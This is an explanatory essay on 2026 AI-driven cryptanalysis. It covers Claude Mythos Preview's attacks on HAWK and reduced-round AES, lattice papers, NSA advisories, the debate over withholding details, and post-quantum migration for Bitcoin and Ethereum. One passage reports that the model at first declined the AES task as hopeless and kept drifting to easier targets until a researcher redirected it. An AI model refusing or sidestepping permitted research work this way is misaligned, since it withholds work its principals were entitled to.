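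Coincidences happen surprisingly early, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. On a curve with n points, the attacker can expect a coincidence after roughly √n attempts. A 256-bit curve has about 2^256 points, so the best public method takes about 2^128 steps, which cryptographers call 128 bits of security.

If a better method took 2^98 steps, the curve would have lost 30 bits of security, and an attack would need about a billion times less work. The table shows how long various attacks would take with a million machines that each perform a trillion steps a second, which is generous to the attacker.

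| Steps needed | Bits lost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128 | None | 11 trillion years |
| 2^98 | 30 | 10,000 years |
| 2^80 | 48 | 2 weeks |
| 2^68 | 60 | 5 minutes |

Losing 30 bits would therefore be major news among cryptographers, but it would not let anyone read a bank's messages. Many would still call the curve broken, because the attack would prove the old estimate wrong and give later attackers a better starting point. If the curve lost 60 bits, anyone with such machines could forge signatures on a blockchain, fake a chip's attestation if it used that curve, or test guesses against SecureDNA's hazard list.

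### HAWK and a shortened AES

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found the flaw in wolfSSL. The first was on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST review over two years.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case with hundreds of dimensions. An attacker must work out how to turn one grid to line up with another. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make this easier. A symmetry is a way of turning a grid so that it lines up with itself, as a quarter turn does with a chessboard's grid of squares. They had not established whether an attacker could find a useful symmetry in HAWK's grid, but the model found one.

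The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to estimate how secure the full cipher is. In the best attacks of this type on seven rounds, the attacker had to try 256 possible values at one stage. The model found a way to make that stage give the same result for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess the value.

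Anthropic also reported early results on two other ciphers:

| Target | Earlier attack | Attack by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, small test version | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Impractical, needing 2^105 chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps | Under 2^30 messages and an hour on a desktop computer |
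| Serpent, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions | Practical |

None of these attacks threatened a system in use. The model also found gains of less than tenfold against a few other algorithms, including Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs.

People contributed little to the discoveries. The researcher who worked on HAWK knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. He or she mostly advised the model on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use. Two copies of the model investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early, but the other found a way to use it, and the two copies eventually agreed. The work took about 60 hours.

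The model first declined to look for a better attack on AES, on the grounds that nobody could improve on such well-studied attacks. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and later sent three more messages, mainly to stop it from switching to easier targets. The model found the main idea three days later. Each of the two attacks cost about $100,000 in computing.

Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2^105 messages, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking the mathematics before they trusted it. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it on the test version and see whether it recovers the key.

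Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed the HAWK result the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). He notes that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security, so doubling the key size would restore them. But larger keys would remove much of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. The attack does not apply to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, because Falcon relies on a different problem.

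Green was most concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a combination of well-known tools that specialists could have put together themselves. This makes the result less impressive as mathematics but more worrying for security, because other schemes may have weaknesses that experts could have found but didn't. Models can search hundreds of schemes for such weaknesses at once.

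*Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) presents CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests built from existing ciphers and other schemes. AI models have already found a way to recover the secret key of an encryption scheme called SpoC, and an error in the published security proof of another, KINDI. The KINDI error shows that even the conditional proofs that link a scheme to a hard problem can be wrong.

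### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on the difficulty of solving equations whose answers contain small errors. Suppose the secret is x = 2, y = 3, and again we keep only remainders after dividing by 17. Then 7x + 4y is 9 and 3x + 5y is 4. If someone publishes 10 and 3 instead, each wrong by 1, solving the equations in the usual way gives x = 12, y = 7, which is far from the secret. An attacker could try every possibility with two unknowns, but ML-KEM has at least 512 unknowns.

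Finding the secret is equivalent to finding a particular point in a lattice. In an unstructured lattice, the numbers that multiply the unknowns are all independent. ML-KEM uses a structured lattice, in which one row of 256 numbers determines the other 255 rows of a block. This makes the keys much smaller, but cryptographers have long worried that an attacker might exploit the pattern.

The papers give some support to that worry. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the papers show one class of structured lattices is weaker than unstructured ones. But he adds that an attacker would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. The result changes what mathematicians believe about these lattices without giving anyone a usable attack.

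Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. NIST assessed the research and remains confident in its standards.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), even finds the papers reassuring, because they suggest that the AI companies have attacked the new standards and that these results are the best they could do. His argument is fair as long as the companies would disclose anything worse. But the evidence comes from only a few months of attempts, while factoring has withstood centuries of them.

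### The December announcements

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies the country's national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its notice said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption.

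On the same day, 2 December, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a calmer joint statement. They judged that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Neither document named an algorithm. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies supported the call to move. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told her that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

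In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers, which many readers had at first connected with the warning. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

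Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also vouched for the discovery, calling it new and valid. Whitehouse said it concerned algorithms in use but posed no immediate threat.

### Which cryptography is affected

The companies and governments have confirmed the weaknesses but have not said which algorithms have them. Valsorda inferred an answer within hours of the NSA's notice. The technical guidance lists several methods for operators to look for, including all elliptic curves except the larger P-384 and P-521. These include P-256, a 256-bit curve that many websites use. The list also includes EdDSA, whose best-known version uses another 256-bit curve, and a family of methods that mostly use curves of about that size. RSA is not on the list,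 and the guidance allows operators to use RSA or P-384 temporarily.

Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would not be much of a threat without progress in building quantum computers, and the notice mentions no such progress.

Hurst read the same list with less confidence. Earlier NSA guidance already required P-384 or RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would probably have written the same list without any new attack. Matishak and Martin add that the guidance does not call the listed methods broken, and that none of them were approved for national security systems. Hurst suspects that the NSA simply knows how long governments take to replace their equipment and expects AI to produce more surprises.

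Hurst's objection seems right about the list, but other evidence has since favoured Valsorda's conclusion. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. On 7 December the *New York Times* reported that AI models had found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, the weakness could be exploited without a quantum computer and affects only a "weaker version" of the method. That description would fit the 256-bit curves, but it could fit others too.

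It is less clear whether RSA is safe. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Bellovin takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Prince knows more about the discovery, but he may have been giving cautious advice about what to replace, since a large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

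The amount of security lost is unknown, and it matters more than which curve is affected. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" might describe an attack so expensive that only a few organisations could carry it out. The phrase would also fit a loss of 30 bits of security, which nobody could exploit today. People outside the companies and governments can reasonably believe that 256-bit curves are weaker than their designers thought, but cannot yet tell whether the weakness can be exploited in practice.

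### Whether to withhold the details

To give defenders time, the companies have limited access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. One patch can fix a flaw in one program, but people have to replace weakened mathematics in every system that uses it, which can take years. During that time, a published method would help attackers more than defenders.

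Even a hint can help an attacker, because someone who knows that an attack on a particular curve exists will search harder for it. But the NSA's notice and the press reports have already given that hint. The method and the size of the loss remain secret, and defenders need to know the size to decide what to replace first.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the secrecy is doing harm. As he understands it, people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued one short statement on 3 December that named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private discoveries. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as an adversary.

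He worries that people without solid information will rush to replace their systems. Engineers had years to plan and test their repairs for the year 2000 problem, which affected programs that stored years as two digits. A hurried replacement now could cause outages in important systems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, also thinks people are reading too much into the notices, and calls the move to new cryptography a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

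Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. He is partly concerned about the NSA's own interest. If the weaknesses have always existed, the agency may have found them first and used them to read other people's messages. Only people with access to classified information can know whether it did.

Briefing more people makes a leak more likely, so the government would have to choose what to tell them. It could start by sharing which algorithms are affected and roughly what resources an attack would take, but not how the attack works. Independent experts could then advise hospitals or banks on how urgently to act without being able to carry out the attack.

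The companies could also give the public some evidence without revealing the method. Outsiders could choose a random point Q on a smaller curve, and a company that found the number k with Q = kG could publish it. Anyone could quickly check the answer. A series of these challenges on increasingly large curves would show roughly how strong the attack was. This would work only if the attack were practical to run and also worked on small curves. Publishing the answers would also confirm which kind of cryptography was affected, which the companies and the government have so far declined to do.

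### Limits on research

Anthropic and OpenAI argue in their statement that AI companies should keep looking for weaknesses, because cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They cite Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on research could leave consumers, companies and the US government more exposed, since fewer researchers would find weaknesses in time to fix them.

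But much of this research has already stopped. In a story carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October, according to one of Reuters' two anonymous sources, and Google's work nearly stopped in November.

The sources said the NSA was considering three further restrictions. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography. The NSA would see any significant finding first. Companies would have to limit how far their customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them. The NSA told the *New York Times* that it was not slowing technology and was working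 with the companies on defence and on research that improves national security.

Sam Altman of OpenAI accepts that the government should decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results, because code-breaking is a "huge national security issue". That concern justifies controlling the details of a working attack more than it justifies stopping the search for weaknesses. The agency that saw the results first would also be one that breaks codes, so it would sometimes have a reason to keep a weakness secret instead of having it repaired.

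A clearance rule would also exclude many of the people best able to help. AI companies employ foreign experts, and one source said that some cryptographers' own work might be classified, leaving them unable to read it. The last comparable American restrictions, on the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s, failed.

Limiting what customers can use the models for involves a harder trade-off. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This may stop some criminals, but a designer testing a new signature scheme asks a model much the same questions as an attacker. In July, Anthropic said it expected AI review to become a powerful tool for creating new standards. If the safeguards are too broad, designers outside the companies could lose that tool.

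The case for secrecy depends on how long it can last. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. One source said some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. A model of equal general ability would not necessarily find the same attack, but if two American companies found the weaknesses independently, others probably can too. That evidence is weaker if the *New York Times* is right that OpenAI replicated a discovery Anthropic had made by October, because OpenAI may have known where to look.

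If the 90-day estimate is right, foreign models will match October's American models by about January 2027. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own cryptography by mid-2027, and that the American and British authorities aim to have the new encryption in place by the start of 2031. Withholding the method can give the best-prepared organisations a useful head start, but it is unlikely to protect everyone else until they have replaced their encryption.

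## Replacing broken cryptography in systems that nobody runs

Changing encryption is easiest where somebody can order it. Anthropic and OpenAI can order it for their own systems, and plan to finish changing the critical ones before their mid-2027 deadline. Nobody can order the change for Bitcoin. Its rules change only when enough of the people who run its computers install new software, and owners must sign to move their coins.

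### What a company has to do

The NSA notice, which Valsorda quotes, tells operators to record which algorithms each system uses to agree on keys, sign data and issue certificates. They can then protect new traffic with a hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that an eavesdropper must break both.

Signatures take longer to replace, because adding a new kind is not enough. A browser accepts a website's certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to a root key that the browser trusts. As Hurst explains, if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root, every browser that still trusts that root is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. So somebody has to remove the old root everywhere.

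Orders don't always work either. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which uses signatures to stop attackers from forging the records that link a website's name to its address. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009. Nearly seventeen years later, some federal domains still lack it.

### What Bitcoin's signatures protect

A bitcoin is an entry in the blockchain with a condition for spending it, usually a signature matching a particular public key. Whoever can produce that signature can spend the coin, and no bank can reverse the payment. The signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve called secp256k1. Neither the AI companies nor the US government has said whether the newly found weaknesses affect that curve.

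An attacker needs the public key to work out the private key. The earliest coins have public keys that anyone can see. Later addresses contain only a hash of the public key, and the owner reveals the key when she spends. If she then receives more coins at the same address, their key is already public. Taproot, an address type introduced in 2021, makes a public key visible from the start again.

Google's quantum researchers estimated in March 2026 that about 6.9 million coins, roughly a third of all bitcoin, had visible public keys. At the 5 December price, they would be worth about $300 billion. They include an estimated 1.1 million coins linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026).

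Hashed addresses protect the remaining coins only against a slow attack. A payment reveals its public key and then usually waits about ten minutes for the next block. With the million machines from the previous section, an attack of 2^80 steps would take two weeks, so a thief could steal only coins whose public keys had been visible that long. An attack of 2^68 steps would take five minutes, so the thief could compute the private key while the payment waited and send a rival payment to himself with a higher fee.

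### The reaction in December

Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on the day before the NSA's notice. Two days later it fell as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December lifted the price by about $1,400 within three minutes, but the price was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

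Some owners appear to have moved their coins. CoinLab's *Satoshi-era bitcoin moves hit at least 2,350 BTC in a day* (2026) reports that 1,350 coins untouched since before 2011 moved in 27 transactions from addresses with visible keys to hashed ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Old Bitcoin Wallets Move $1.2 Billion, Rattling Crypto Market* (2026) reports that nearly 28,000 coins moved from wallets dormant for at least seven years. The blockchain does not show whether an owner or a thief made these transfers, but a worried owner would move coins to a hashed address.

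*Bitcoin Developers Propose Quantum-Proof SHRINCS Signatures as Binance Moves $15 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the exchange Binance alone moved 340,526 coins to fresh addresses. That is about twelve times as many as all the long-dormant wallets moved. Binance's managers could decide to move its coins, but moving the old coins depends on thousands of separate people, some of whom have died.

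On 3 December, nine Bitcoin developers announced that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority and promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027 (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026, *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*). They had no private information about the weaknesses, and stressed that adoption would depend on Bitcoin's users. Bitcoin's Taproot upgrade took almost four years from proposal to activation. At that pace, a change drafted in January 2027 would take effect near the end of 2030, though fear may speed it up.

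### The cost of larger signatures

A Bitcoin signature takes 64 bytes. One made with ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the NSA's preferred scheme, takes 2,420, and the spender must also supply a public key of 1,312 bytes. Bitcoin limits each block to 4 million units, and a byte of signature data counts as one unit. An average transaction spends 2.27 earlier payments, each of which needs its own signature. It now takes about 1,030 units, so a block holds around 3,900 transactions. With ML-DSA-44, it would take about 9,350 units, and a block would hold about 430.

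*OP_CHECKSHRINCS*, by Jonas Nick, compares the alternatives. Nick works at the Bitcoin company Blockstream and signed the developers' statement. The table adds figures for ML-DSA-44, calculated the same way.

| Signature scheme | Size of a signature | Transactions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Schnorr, used with Taproot today | 64 bytes | 6.5 |
| SHRINCS, compact form | 580 bytes | Up to 3 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 0.7 |
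| ML-DSA, next size up | 3,309 bytes | 0.5 |
| SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hashes | 7,872 bytes | 0.36 |

Larger blocks would restore some capacity. Nick calculates that computers can check hash-based signatures more than six times faster per byte than Schnorr signatures, so blocks could in theory grow sixfold without taking longer to verify. But Bitcoin's users have fought over block size before, and Nick thinks that combining an increase with the switch to hash-based signatures would probably make both proposals fail.

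### A signature made from hashes

SHRINCS, a signature scheme that Nick helped to develop, uses only hash functions. In the basic version of such a scheme, Ana prepares to sign one "yes" or "no" by picking two random numbers and publishing their hashes. She reveals the first number for "yes" or the second for "no", and anyone can check it against its hash. But if she signs "yes" one day and "no" the next with the same pair, both numbers are public and anybody can sign for her. Practical schemes put many such one-time keys under a single Merkle root.

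SHRINCS keeps signatures small by counting how many keys the owner has used. This is dangerous on a phone or laptop, because restoring an old backup also restores the old count, and the next signature may reuse a key. Nick wants the count to stay inside a dedicated signing device. If the device breaks, its replacement uses a second method that needs no count but produces signatures of about 4,300 bytes. A mistake with the count exposes only one owner's coins, unlike a flaw in a new mathematical assumption, which would expose everyone's.

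*Design for a Bitcoin cryptography upgrade* (Poinsot and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by ten developers, builds on this scheme. It describes a new kind of address that contains a Merkle root of the ways its owner may spend. One way uses SHRINCS, and another uses P-521, a much larger elliptic curve whose signatures take only about 130 bytes and work with many of the methods that wallets rely on now. Each wallet must include a SHRINCS option, so that the network can later switch off P-521 without leaving anyone unable to spend their coins.

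The choice of hashes looks sound. Anthropic's November papers had just reduced confidence in structured lattices, which ML-DSA relies on. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, quotes the exchange Coinbase as saying that the papers do not affect hash-based signatures. BlackRock, Coinbase and Fidelity support the design, according to Faisal.

*SHRINCS*, the first draft of the specification, states that safe use requires at least one new type of address. If SHRINCS were added as an option to existing Taproot addresses, a thief who could break the curve would ignore it and sign with the visible key. Every owner who wants protection must therefore make a transaction to move their coins. Bitcoin has roughly 160 million separate unspent entries, and moving them all at the present rate would take about four months, even if nobody used Bitcoin for anything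 else.

### Whether to freeze coins that do not move

Nobody can move the coins of owners who have died or lost their keys. Jameson Lopp, who co-founded the bitcoin storage company Casa, and five others propose a deadline in BIP-361. About three years after post-quantum addresses became available, the network would stop people from sending coins to old addresses. Two years later it would reject the old signatures, which would freeze all the coins that still depend on them.

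Supporters argue that once the curve is broken, the network cannot distinguish an owner from a thief, because a valid signature is the only proof of ownership it can check. Leaving the coins alone would give them to whoever had the attack first, perhaps a hostile state. People who had moved their coins would suffer too because, as Nick points out, secure coins become worthless if thieves overrun the rest of the network.

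Opponents call a freeze confiscation. It could take coins from an owner who is in prison, or who left them for a child to collect in ten years. Bitcoin is supposed to ensure that nobody can take your coins without your key, and a majority that cancels one group's coins could later cancel another's. Prior (2026), in *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*, reports that Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds more bitcoin than any other listed company, rejects a freeze. The ten developers take no position as a group. Smith (2026), in *Bitcoin's Quantum Upgrade Faces a Bigger Migration Problem*, argues that it is harder to move existing coins without effectively seizing any of them than to choose new signatures.

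Unlike the reversal of The DAO, which took money from a thief, a freeze would take money from owners who had broken no rule. But refusing to freeze would not protect them if an attack became practical. The better decision depends on when that happens, and people can hardly judge whether five years is too long or too short if they do not know how much security the curve has lost.

A zero-knowledge proof could let some owners reclaim their frozen coins. Most modern wallets compute their private keys by hashing a secret seed, which the owner keeps as a list of words. A thief who works out a private key from a public one still cannot reverse the hash to find the seed. The owner could therefore show that the coins are hers by proving that she knows the seed, without revealing it. BIP-361 suggests this as a later step. It would not help with the coins from 2009, because wallets then had no seeds.

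Hunter Beast, another Bitcoin developer, has suggested a compromise called Hourglass, which would let only one of the oldest entries move per block. Most of the coins thought to be Satoshi's are in entries of 50 coins each, so a thief would need about five months to take all 1.1 million. The delay would soften the effect on the price, but the thief would still get the coins.

### Ethereum's plan

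Ethereum's developers change its rules more often than Bitcoin's do, and its users have already accepted one disputed rescue. But Ethereum uses elliptic curves in more places. Owners sign transactions with the same curve that Bitcoin uses, and most accounts keep one address, so their public keys become visible after the first payment.

The computers that agree on new blocks, called validators, use another curve, BLS12-381. Valsorda warns that the name is misleading, because the relevant group of points has a size of only 255 bits. Validators put down a deposit and lose part of it if they sign two conflicting blocks. Someone who could forge their signatures could make honest validators appear to cheat and destroy their deposits.

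These signatures are difficult to replace because they can be added together. Each is a point on the curve, and the sum of 30,000 of them is a single 96-byte point that anyone can check against the sum of the public keys. Hash-based signatures cannot be added in this way. If 30,000 validators each sent a 3,000-byte signature, the total would be 90 megabytes every 12 seconds.

Under a plan called Lean Ethereum, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation plan to have one computer check all the hash-based signatures and publish a succinct proof that they are valid. The proof also relies on hashes. Nick estimates that a similar proof of 500 kilobytes per block would give Bitcoin about 6.7 transactions per second, slightly more than now, but calls the engineering complexity "massive". Lean Ethereum also depends on Poseidon, the young hash function for which Claude Mythos Preview found a slightly better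 attack in July. Proofs take much less computation with Poseidon, but it has been studied far less than the hash function in Bitcoin.

Ethereum must also replace the short elliptic-curve commitments it uses for large batches of data. Many services built on top of it prove their transactions with elliptic-curve SNARKs, and each service has to change its own software. Nearly all validators would respond to a deadline because they are online and have money at stake, but the owner of a forgotten account would not.

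### Failures that reach back in time

Changing the algorithm does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. If an eavesdropper stored a hospital's traffic in 2024 and can break its key exchange in 2030, he can read the 2024 records. Hospitals should therefore replace key exchange first, even if nobody can break it yet.

Breaking a signature scheme mostly undermines trust in later signatures, but a forger can also backdate a new document. A contract signed in 2020 remains good evidence only if someone can show that its signature existed before the scheme was broken, for instance because a blockchain already contained the signature's hash by then.

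Some commitments keep their secrets but stop binding. Ana's sealed bid used a hash, so a broken curve would not affect it. Many systems instead use a commitment of the form

C = mG + rH,

where m is the secret, r is a random number, and G and H are public points on a curve. On the small curve from the previous section, let G = (5, 1) and H = (0, 6). Ana commits to a bid of 4 with r = 3 and publishes C = (16, 13). Every possible bid gives this same C for some value of r, so no computer will ever find her bid from C alone.

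But Ana can cheat if she solves the elliptic-curve problem and finds that H = 7G. Her commitment is then 4G + 21G = 25G, which is the same point as 6G because the multiples of G repeat every 19 steps. To claim she bid 10, she opens it with r = 13, since 10G + 13H = 10G + 91G = 101G, which is also 6G. This matters for a commitment that nobody has opened yet, but not for an auction that ended years ago.

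Elliptic-curve SNARKs can fail in a similar way. Old proofs in the common schemes would still hide the evidence behind them, but an attacker could recompute the secret numbers that participants destroyed after setup and use them to forge new proofs.

The two millionaires may be less well protected. If their oblivious transfer used an elliptic curve and the second millionaire kept the messages, he could later recover both codes from each pair. He could then repeat the comparison with any figure in place of his own wealth, and about 32 comparisons would reveal the first millionaire's exact wealth.

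### Which tools are exposed

The NSA's list of methods to look for, which exempts P-384 and P-521, is a cautious basis for an audit.

| Tool | Where it uses elliptic curves | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct proofs | Most of the shortest SNARKs | STARKs, already in wide use but with larger proofs |
| Personhood credentials | Issuers' signatures, tags for each site and many of the proofs | Hash-based and lattice-based designs, mostly still in research |
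| DNA screening | SecureDNA's blinded lookup | Lattice-based lookups, still in research |
| Attestation | Intel's signatures use P-256, while AMD's and Nvidia's use P-384 | ML-DSA, a finished standard that needs new firmware or chips |
| Signed media | Cameras often use P-256, though C2PA also allows larger curves and RSA | P-384 or RSA for now, and later ML-DSA |

Some services that advertise STARKs are still exposed if elliptic-curve cryptography is broken. They wrap the final proof in an elliptic-curve SNARK because a shorter proof costs less to check on Ethereum. An attacker who can forge the SNARK doesn't need to forge the STARK inside it.

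DNA screening could lose its secrecy retroactively. SecureDNA's database server holds H(h)^k for each hazard h. An operator who knows one hazard on the list and can solve the elliptic-curve problem can work out k, then test guesses against every order the server has recorded. The earlier estimate that hashing all possible 30-base sequences would take 13 days suggests that little secrecy would remain. The simpler design that Sherman and colleagues suggested for a public list avoids this danger.

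If the cryptography behind personhood credentials were broken, an attacker could forge credentials for people who don't exist and link real people's old accounts. Switching to new signatures would stop the forgeries, but it could not undo links the attacker had already made.

Several tools do not need replacing. The hospitals' addition and the warhead inspection use no elliptic curves, and the records of AI training rely on hashes and Merkle trees. Operators may still use curves to sign reports or encrypt connections, but they can replace those parts without redesigning the tools themselves.

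### Algorithms that people can change

Hurst recommends that buyers ask a supplier, before buying a device, to show how to change the algorithm that checks its software updates. If that requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. He also wants operators to practise such changes on working systems, so that their first attempt does not come during an emergency.

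Making a system's cryptography replaceable also creates risks. A system that accepts either old or new signatures is only as secure as the weaker kind, so somebody must be able to switch the old kind off. Whoever has that power could also replace a good algorithm with a bad one, or lock out an opponent by rejecting their signatures. A smart contract that nobody can change avoids this risk, but if its proofs rely on an elliptic curve that is later broken, its users can only withdraw their money or hope that the whole network changes its rules.

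The new Bitcoin design tries to settle the matter in advance with a "tripwire", a rule that would disable P-521 once somebody demonstrated on the blockchain that they could break it. Everyone who chose the new address would have accepted this rule and would already have a SHRINCS key as a backup, so disabling P-521 would not confiscate anyone's coins. Poinsot and colleagues concede that only a well-meaning codebreaker would trigger the rule, because a thief would quietly take the coins instead. They value it mainly as a reason for wallets to set up the SHRINCS key properly. If a thief broke P-521 first, Bitcoin's users would still have to notice the thefts and agree to disable it themselves.
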